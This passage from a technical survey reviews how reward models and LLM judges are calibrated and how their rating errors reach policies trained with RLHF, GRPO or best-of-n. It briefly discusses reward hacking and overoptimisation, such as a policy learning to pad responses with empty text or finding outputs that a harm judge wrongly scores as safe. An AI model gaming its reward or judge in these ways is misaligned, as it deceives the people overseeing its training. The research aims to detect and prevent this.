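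In practice the forecasts do not collapse to 1 and 9, because the reward model starts from a language model that already associates higher digits with better work, and because a response that wins one comparison may lose another. The 32-billion-parameter version gave expected ratings of 7.04 to a correct solution to a geometry problem and 3.63 to an incorrect one. On 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts had picked, it generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. This is a sensible use of the scale, though such clear-cut cases are the easiest to rate.

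To tie the scale more closely to quality, the researchers added labels to the training data: bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9). Their first loss treated all ratings within the correct tier equally. They then modified it to favour ratings near the ends of the scale again, because this improved accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Within the top tier, the loss is therefore still lower for a 9 than for a 7, regardless of how people would rate the response.

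The paper reports the following results for the models with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| OPRM, preferences only | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The researchers merged the nine ratings into the three tiers before computing any of these ECEs, so the drop from 10.62% to 5.18% comes from the quality labels, not the merging. Tier ECE does not depend on how a forecast divides its probability among 7, 8 and 9, so it cannot detect the distortion that the loss encourages within a tier.

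Higher accuracy may explain most of the drop in ECE. Panchenko and colleagues proved that the ECE of a consistently overconfident classifier cannot exceed its error rate. Here the error rate fell from 19.0% to 9.1%, and ECE was 56% of the error rate before and 57% after. The accuracy figures probably refer to the tiers, since the same two models scored 91.3% and 88.9% at ranking RewardBench pairs. If so, training on the labels made the model pick the right tier more often, and its overconfidence shrank only in proportion to its error rate. The labels are an imperfect stand-in for human ratings, because GPT-4o helped produce them for both training and testing.

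The paper compares OPRM with classifiers trained on the same labels, but only on ranking, where the better classifier scored 70.6 and OPRM scored 73.9. A calibration comparison with a plain classifier trained on the three tiers with the log score would also have been useful, because that loss is strictly proper for tier probabilities.

### Ratings from users' reactions

*WildReward* trains on labels closer to real ratings, drawn from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model classified the user's reaction to each response, based on their next message, as explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. After dropping the neutral class, the researchers had 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4. The training loss is the ranked logarithmic score, so the reward model minimizes its expected loss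 by predicting the true rating probabilities.

Those probabilities apply only to users who react clearly. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and the rest were neutral. So 17% of all users reacted negatively, compared with 94% of those who reacted clearly. An operator who wants to know how many users will complain needs the 17% figure.

A reward model could also be perfectly calibrated to users' reactions and still penalise proper refusals, because people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, 0.3% of the data. In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where answering was right.

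The paper's calibration test uses pairs instead of ratings. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, the researchers converted the gap between two scores into a confidence with Platt scaling:

confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

They fitted a and b on half of the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. The comparison is fair only if ArmoRM's scores were rescaled in the same way, which is unclear from the paper's description of the test.

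Platt scaling can also give an ECE close to 0 when the gaps carry no information, because the fit would then set a to about 0 and forecast the same probability for every pair. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the gaps help to identify doubtful cases, since accuracy rose from about 78% on all pairs to 87% on the half with gaps above 0.2.

Raising both scores in every pair by one step would not affect this test. A second test compared scores across prompts, using 948 held-out responses. It measured how often a response with a positive user reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction. WildReward did clearly better than models trained on preference pairs, which supports using one quality threshold for all prompts, at least when users' reactions are the target. But raising every score equally would not affect this result either, and neither test checks the probabilities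 of ratings 1 to 4, which the loss function is suited to.

### How to measure calibration on pairs

*RewardUQ* explains that ECE for preferences can be misleading when it is computed only on the preferred responses, which data sets usually list first. Suppose a reward model gives one response in each of 100 pairs a 70% chance of winning, and that response is preferred in 70 of them. The model's pair probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But the preferred responses have forecasts of 0.7 in 70 cases and 0.3 in 30 cases, and all count as wins, so the ECE computed on them alone is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Counting every pair in both directions fixes this. Of the 100 forecasts of 0.7, 70 are now wins and 30 are losses, so the ECE is 0.

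The study compared four methods that give a reward with an interval around it. Two train several versions of part of the model and measure how far they disagree, one switches off random parts of the network, and one uses a Bayesian output layer. The researchers trained on preferences and, where possible, accepted only settings with an ECE below 0.05 on validation pairs. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, most ECEs were below 0.10. The smaller models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they were more certain. No method was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

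The intervals have even lower calibration errors, typically below 0.04, but the measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the interval. A method that gave every pair an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly, so the researchers ranked the methods by a separate score, which rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident wrong ones.

*RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one true reward, and its intervals reflect uncertainty about that reward due to limited data. They don't predict how widely people's ratings will vary. With enough data, the interval would shrink to zero even for a poem that half of readers love and half hate.

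*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration on pairs does not extend to choosing among several responses either. Suppose all six possible orders of three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely, but a model gives A-B-C and C-B-A a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. The model correctly gives each response a 50% chance of beating each of the others, but it gives B a 1/6 chance of being best, when the true chance is 1/3.

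Thies and colleagues then examined reward models from the RewardBench2 leaderboard, which pick the best of four responses. They converted the four rewards into probabilities with exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) and computed the ECE of the top choice. Models with low ECE also tended to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, so confidence can follow it more closely, whereas a single small error makes a proof invalid.

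They take the imperfect match as a sign that calibration measures something beyond accuracy, but it may partly measure the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give the top response a probability of 0.48, and multiplying them by five raises that to 0.98 without changing the ranking. For a reward model that never learned from comparisons, the scale is a matter of convention, and fitting a single temperature could change the model's place in the ECE ranking.

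None of the five papers reports an RPS among its main results. *RewardUQ* and Thies et al. work with preferences and rankings, which have no rating scale to apply it to. The models trained in the other three papers give a probability for every step of an ordered scale, so their forecasts were enough to compute it.

| Paper | What it calls calibration | What it measured | Did near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
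| Afsharrad and colleagues | Small reward gaps on wrongly ranked pairs | Average gap in raw reward units; separately, errors in predicted grades | Yes for predicted grades, without regard to confidence |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Tier probabilities that match tier labels | ECE after merging nine ratings into three tiers | No; errors within a tier cost nothing |
| *WildReward* | Confidence in a pair that matches accuracy | ECE on pairs after Platt scaling | No |
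| *RewardUQ* | Preference probabilities and intervals that match observed choices | ECE on pairs in both directions; violations of the intervals | No |
| Thies and colleagues | Ranking probabilities that match observed rankings | ECE of the top choice among four responses | No |

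## How rating errors reach the trained policy

Most training algorithms need a single number for each response, so developers have to turn the judge's forecast, a set of rating probabilities, into a reward. They can use the mean rating, the most likely rating, or the probability that the rating reaches an action level. The reward then either updates the policy or selects the best of several responses. Some forecast errors cancel out in this process and others change what the policy learns, but a calibration score often does not show which kind a judge makes.

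### Mean or most likely rating

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings 3, 4 and 5 for one response, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the mean ratings are 4.3 and 3.7.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods in 120 cases, covering four judges, two benchmarks of response pairs, and prompts with and without written reasoning. The mean picked the preferred response more accurately in 92 of them. These are the results on RewardBench for two judges that scored single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first:

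| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely rating | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy of the mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied on the most likely rating | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

A tie counts as half right, so breaking ties with the mean adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points for Llama, which is nearly all of their 4.0 and 7.1 point improvements. The mean helps mainly because it separates responses that have the same most likely rating. This matters for training because two responses with the same reward give the algorithm no basis for favouring either. Written reasoning narrows the forecast and removes much of the benefit, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama's mean to 72.7%.

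A finer scale also breaks ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's separate scores for two responses conflict with its own direct comparison of them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and single ratings from 1 to 5, this happened for 23.3% of pairs. Averaging over the rating probabilities lowered the figure to 17.1%, a 100-point scale lowered it to 17.9%, and both together lowered it to 14.9%. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so part of this drop again comes from broken ties.

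As printed, the paper's formula applies the exponential function to probabilities instead of logits, which would squeeze every score between 49.7 and 51.3 on the 100-point scale. The order of the scores would hardly change, so the results could still hold, but nobody could read the scores as expected ratings.

The same study trained policies on the judge's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed opponent:

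| Policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before DPO | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| with single ratings, 1 to 5 | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| with mean ratings, 100-point scale | 24.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before DPO | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| with single ratings, 1 to 5 | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| with mean ratings, 100-point scale | 18.8% | 18.5% |

The gains of 16.21 and 10.69 points that the paper reports for its method over the five-point baseline are actually gains over the models before DPO. Over the five-point baseline, the win rate rose by 3.2 and 3.7 points, or by 1.4 and 1.7 points after adjusting for length. Each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points, so this is weak evidence that mean ratings train a better policy, although both models improved.

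### Which errors change the policy

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from the known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r is the reward. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of answer y₁ against answer y₂ by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so only differences between rewards for the same prompt matter.

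Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give three answers, which people rate 2, 3 and 4 on average. With β = 1, four judges lead to these policies:

| Judge | Rewards | Share of each answer | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 4 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 3.58 |
| 1.5 too strict | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 3.58 |
| Compressed | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 3.32 |
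| Top two swapped | 2, 4, 3 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 3.15 |

The strict judge does no harm, because an offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels. The compressed judge turns the range from 1 to 5 into 2 to 4, which is an even form of the central tendency that audits look for. Halving all the differences has the same effect in the formula as doubling β, so halving β would undo it. This works only if the compression is even. If a judge turns every 5 into a 4 and leaves the 4s alone, the two ratings tie, and no value of β will separate them.

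The last judge does the most damage. Its rewards have the same overall distribution as the human ratings, so population match is perfect. Quantile matching would not correct the error, because it never reverses the order of rewards.

ECE can miss this error too. In the next example, half of a judge's prompts look like prompt 1 and half like prompt 2:

| Prompt | Answer | Forecast | Mean | Human rating |
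|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 for certain | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 on 1, 0.5 on 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | C | 0.5 on 1, 0.5 on 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 2 for certain | 2 | 2 |

The judge is calibrated at all four levels from the first section. For example, half the answers with the split forecast get a 1 and half get a 5. Every version of its ECE is 0, and its RPS of 0.125 is much better than the constant forecast's 0.219. Yet on every prompt it gives the worse answer the higher reward. Its forecasts roughly track which prompts get good answers, which lowers its RPS but doesn't help training. Detecting the error requires comparing answers to the same prompt.

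Real judges show a milder version of this conflict. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrated judges of response pairs against preferences from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemma 2 9B, temperature scaling gave a slightly better ECE than reinforcement learning with a Brier reward (0.083 against 0.088). But the judge trained with reinforcement learning had a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122) and agreed with the majority preference on 87% of pairs instead of 81%. A developer choosing by ECE would have picked the judge that prefers the wrong response more often.

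### Standardised rewards and real training runs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The accurate rewards 2, 3 and 4 and the compressed rewards 2.5, 3 and 3.5 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. GRPO therefore removes compression that is uniform within each group, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt.

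Standardising also discards the size of the differences between rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in groups of two, only the order of the rewards counts. Rewards of 3.00 and 3.01 push the policy as hard as rewards of 1 and 5, so the algorithm can amplify a difference that is only noise. Conversely, *DDO-RM* (2026) predicts that a method using the reward values themselves will be more sensitive to miscalibration than methods that use only the order of pairs, but does not test this.

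*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained 16 models with 7 billion parameters each, one for every combination of two environments and eight linear corrections of the reward. Consistent with the theory, the choice of correction made almost no difference to the trained models. The rewards came from executed code, however, not from a judge's ratings.

The forecasting study tests more directly which reward errors reach the policy. It retrained copies of a reward model to value headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less. It then continued training six policies with each of eight altered copies and an unaltered one, for 54 runs in total. Before the runs, it used the within-prompt covariance between a feature, such as length, and the change in reward to predict how the policies would change. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt has zero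 within-prompt covariance with any feature, so it should have no effect.

Excluding two altered copies that made responses run to the length limit, the predicted direction was correct in all 20 cases where it was the same for every starting policy. The prediction also explained 82% of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length. So the judge errors to look for are those that vary with some feature of the responses to the same prompt. An analyst can check for them before training, using samples from the current policy and some human ratings.

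The runs also suggest that lowering β corrects compression less than the formula implies. The initial response did not depend on β at all, and the later response levelled off at about half of what the formula predicts. In one experiment, the policy behaved as if β were 0.003 to 0.007 higher than its set value of 0.005. On those figures, halving β would increase the eventual response by only about 25% to 45%. In the study's theory, the response is proportional to the reward differences, so a judge that halves them should halve the response both early and late in training, and undoing that would require doubling the response. Stretching the rewards back to their original range avoids this problem.

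### Choosing the best of n responses

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest reward. That response's score usually overstates its quality. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a judge adds random noise with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 4.25 but an average true quality of 3.62.

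A calibrated mean avoids this inflation. Here it would be halfway between the score and 3, because half of the variance in the scores is noise. It would choose the same response and correctly predict an average of 3.62. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves more generally that if each response's reward is its expected quality given all the available data, then any selection that uses only those data has an average quality equal to its average reward.

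Calibration must hold within each prompt. For the judge with answers A to D, choosing the higher-scored answer to each prompt gives an average forecast of 3.5 but an average human rating of 2.5, which is lower than the 3.0 average from choosing at random.

Within-prompt calibration would survive if training reached the exact KL-regularised optimum. The optimal policy changes an answer's probability only through its reward, so among answers to a prompt with the same reward, the mix of good and bad ones stays the same. Real training changes this mix, because an update that makes one response more likely also affects many others. For example, a judge might predict a mean rating of 4.5 for each of 100 responses, of which 90 are good (average human rating 4.7) and 10 are padded with impressive but empty text (2.7). The average human rating is then 4.5, as predicted. If the policy learns to pad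 half of its responses, the prediction stays at 4.5 but the average human rating falls to 3.7. Training also moves the policy towards very high rewards, where the calibration data may have contained few cases.

### Overoptimisation

Too much optimisation against a reward model can lower quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023, as Aouad and colleagues recount. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a proxy on its preferences, and optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

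In best-of-n sampling, a larger n could not lower average quality if a higher reward always meant higher expected quality within a prompt. An offset or uniform compression of the rewards therefore cannot cause the fall in quality. For at least some prompts, the responses with the highest rewards must be worse on average than those with slightly lower rewards.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain is about σ√(2 min(K, log M)), where σ is the spread in quality, K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons (the exact bound also depends on how relevant the comparisons are to a given prompt). They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels,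 a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a fit in log M and 57% for a fit in M.

Increasing M by a factor of 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make stronger optimisation safe. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so they do not capture how training changes the mix of responses.

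The forecasting study shows that predictions about that change can quickly become wrong. The researchers ranked altered reward models by how much they expected each to widen the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The ranking was nearly right over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order of the altered models had reversed, though the order of three real reward-model upgrades held. So checking a judge only once before a long run is probably not enough.

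### SWE-RM and the case for calibrated rewards

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published claim that calibration matters for training. Its reward model takes the full record of an AI agent's attempt to fix a software problem and outputs the probability r that the attempt succeeded. The labels are binary, so there are no near misses and the RPS reduces to the Brier score.

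The argument compares two versions of the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy. With c = 1 for a successful attempt τ and c = 0 for a failed one, they are:

- actual gradient: E[r(τ) ∇log π(τ)]
- ideal gradient: E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

Shum and colleagues conclude that the two gradients are equal if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that E[c | r] = r. Calibration error would then bias the gradient, and ECE would approximate the size of that bias.

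Calibration alone does not make the average gradient under the reward r equal the average gradient under the true outcome c. A reward model that gives every attempt the base rate has an ECE of 0, but a constant reward produces an average gradient of zero, so the policy learns nothing. Calibration only constrains the average of c among attempts with the same r, and those attempts can differ in ways that affect both c and the gradient. The gradients are equal if r is the true probability of success for each individual attempt. Adding 0.2 to every reward of a calibrated model raises its ECE without changing the average gradient. The paper also states that miscalibration always increases the gradient's variance, but halving every score of a calibrated model cuts the variance to a quarter.

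The experiments began with two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the share of solved problems by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they were used as training rewards, the policy improved steadily with the first, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second. The first model had about a third of the second's ECE, but it also had a much higher AUC (by 0.095), which is the probability that a random successful attempt scores above a random failed one. The two models had learned from different mixes of data as well.

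For the main experiment, the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four kinds of reward. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the policy solved 54.8% when the reward combined SWE-RM's score with the results of software tests, and 51.8% with test results alone. That is a difference of 15 problems. On four other benchmarks, the policies solved:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
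|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The experiment in the bottom row shows that a bad reward model can ruin training. Poor calibration may not have been the reason, because the poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUC and had learned from 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. The researchers could have isolated calibration by distorting SWE-RM's own scores without changing their order.

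The study's other results suggest that ECE matters little for best-of-n. When the researchers varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data, ECE on the stronger agent's attempts ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but the share of problems solved by the best-scored of 32 attempts stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%. The highest share came from a model with an ECE of 0.299.

Compression does matter when a reward model's score is combined with another reward. With SWE-RM, a solved problem earns 1 plus the model's score, and an unsolved one earns only the score (minus 0.5 if the agent did not finish). If the scores covered only half as wide a range, the tests would count for more relative to them, and standardising the total would not restore the balance. Similarly, if a pipeline subtracts a harm rating from a helpfulness rating, compressing one gives the other more weight.

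### A closer test with one underlying model

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closer to isolating the effect of calibration. They built two judges on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One takes the probability that a mathematical answer is correct from the next-token probabilities, and the other uses an output layer trained for making decisions. They recalibrated both judges on the same 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards still affected training.

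| Reward | ECE on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 72.2% |
| Random | | 72.8% |
| Next-token judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | | 76.9% |

Halving ECE went with a gain of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), so it is unclear whether the better-calibrated judge trained a better policy. The difference may be small because both judges mainly erred by scoring answers too low, which cancels to the extent that it affects all answers to a problem equally, and because the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups, leaving nothing useful to rank. The judges ranked answers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943.

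The decision judge's calibration also did not carry over to harder problems. When the policy trained only on problems it mostly got wrong, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were right 17% of the time. The trained policy scored 74.1% and one trained on the correct answers scored 75.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The study used binary labels and one run per reward, and its authors' company makes the decision judge. Even so, it is better evidence than SWE-RM about the effect of calibration, because its two judges have so much in common.

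### Monitoring a policy that keeps improving

Teams that monitor a judge during training often test it on fresh responses from the policy. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that this can make a good judge look inaccurate. They consider a judge that checks one requirement, such as putting the final answer in a box, and a team that tests how well the judge's scores predict overall success. If q is the share of failed responses that meet the requirement, a judge that checks the requirement perfectly has an AUC of 1 − q/2.

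On school mathematics problems, training raised the share of correct, boxed answers from 30% to 65%. It also taught the policy to box nearly every answer, so q, the share of failures that were boxed, rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The AUC of a perfect box-checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance, although the checker had not changed. Nearly all the remaining failures were boxed wrong answers, which the checker was not designed to detect.

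Retraining the judge on the new responses can make it worse, because few of them contain the fault it should detect. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each judge on responses that fail the requirement it checks, and keeping such responses in the retraining data. RPS skill has a similar weakness, because an unchanged judge can stop outperforming the constant forecast once nearly all responses earn a 4 or 5.

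### Two responses with the same mean harm

Suppose a judge assigns probability 1 to a harm rating of 2 for response P. For response Q, it assigns probability 0.75 to a rating of 1 and 0.25 to a rating of 5. The pipeline blocks responses with a harm rating of 4 or more.

| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 2 | 2 |
| Most likely harm | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of harm 4 or more | 0 | 0.25 |

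A reward based on mean harm is the same for P and Q, and one based on the most likely rating is higher for Q. If the reward is minus the probability of reaching the action level and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of Q against P by exp(−0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.08.

Weighting the boundaries between ratings is a compromise for scales on which lower levels of harm also matter. The mean rating gives every boundary the same weight, because it is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each boundary. For P these probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and for Q they are all 0.25, so both sums are 1. If the boundary between 3 and 4 has a weight of 5 and the others keep a weight of 1, P's total stays at 1 and Q's rises to 0.25 × 8 = 2, so Q counts as twice as harmful as P.

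The same weights can be applied to the RPS when choosing the judge. If Q's probabilities are right, a judge that is certain of harm 2 has an RPS of 0.375, compared with 0.1875 for the honest forecast. The action level accounts for 8% of this difference, because the largest error is at the harmless boundary between 1 and 2. The weights raise this share to 31%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a more general form of caution that lowers the mean quality score by a measure of how far the forecast extends below it. The equivalent for harm would raise the mean by a measure of how far the forecast extends above it, adding 1.5 to Q's mean and nothing to P's. In their tests on ordinary preferences, the adjustment raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are small, so the main reason to use it for harm is the severity of rare disasters.

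All of these rewards depend on the judge assigning accurate probabilities to rare, severe ratings. A judge that reasons before rating may put nearly all its probability on a rating of 1, which hides the risk of a severe one. A policy trained to lower the probability of a harm rating of 4 or more will also tend to find responses for which the judge wrongly reports a probability near 0, so human raters should check some of the responses to which the judge assigns the lowest probabilities.

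The four uses of a judge therefore call for different tests:

| Use | Metrics that inform it | Metrics that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Ranking accuracy and tie rate within each prompt; human ratings of the chosen responses | ECE; population match; average offset; correlations pooled over prompts |
| Policy training | Ranking accuracy within each prompt on the policy's current responses; covariance of the judge's errors with features such as length | ECE on a fixed test set; population match; best-of-n results alone |
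| Filtering at an action level | Brier score and calibration at that boundary; share of harmful responses that pass | Mean or most likely rating; top-rating ECE; within-one accuracy; pairwise accuracy |
| Monitoring | Human ratings of a random sample of current responses; calibration on that sample; tests on a fixed set that contains failures | Average reward; AUC or RPS skill on current responses alone; an old population match |
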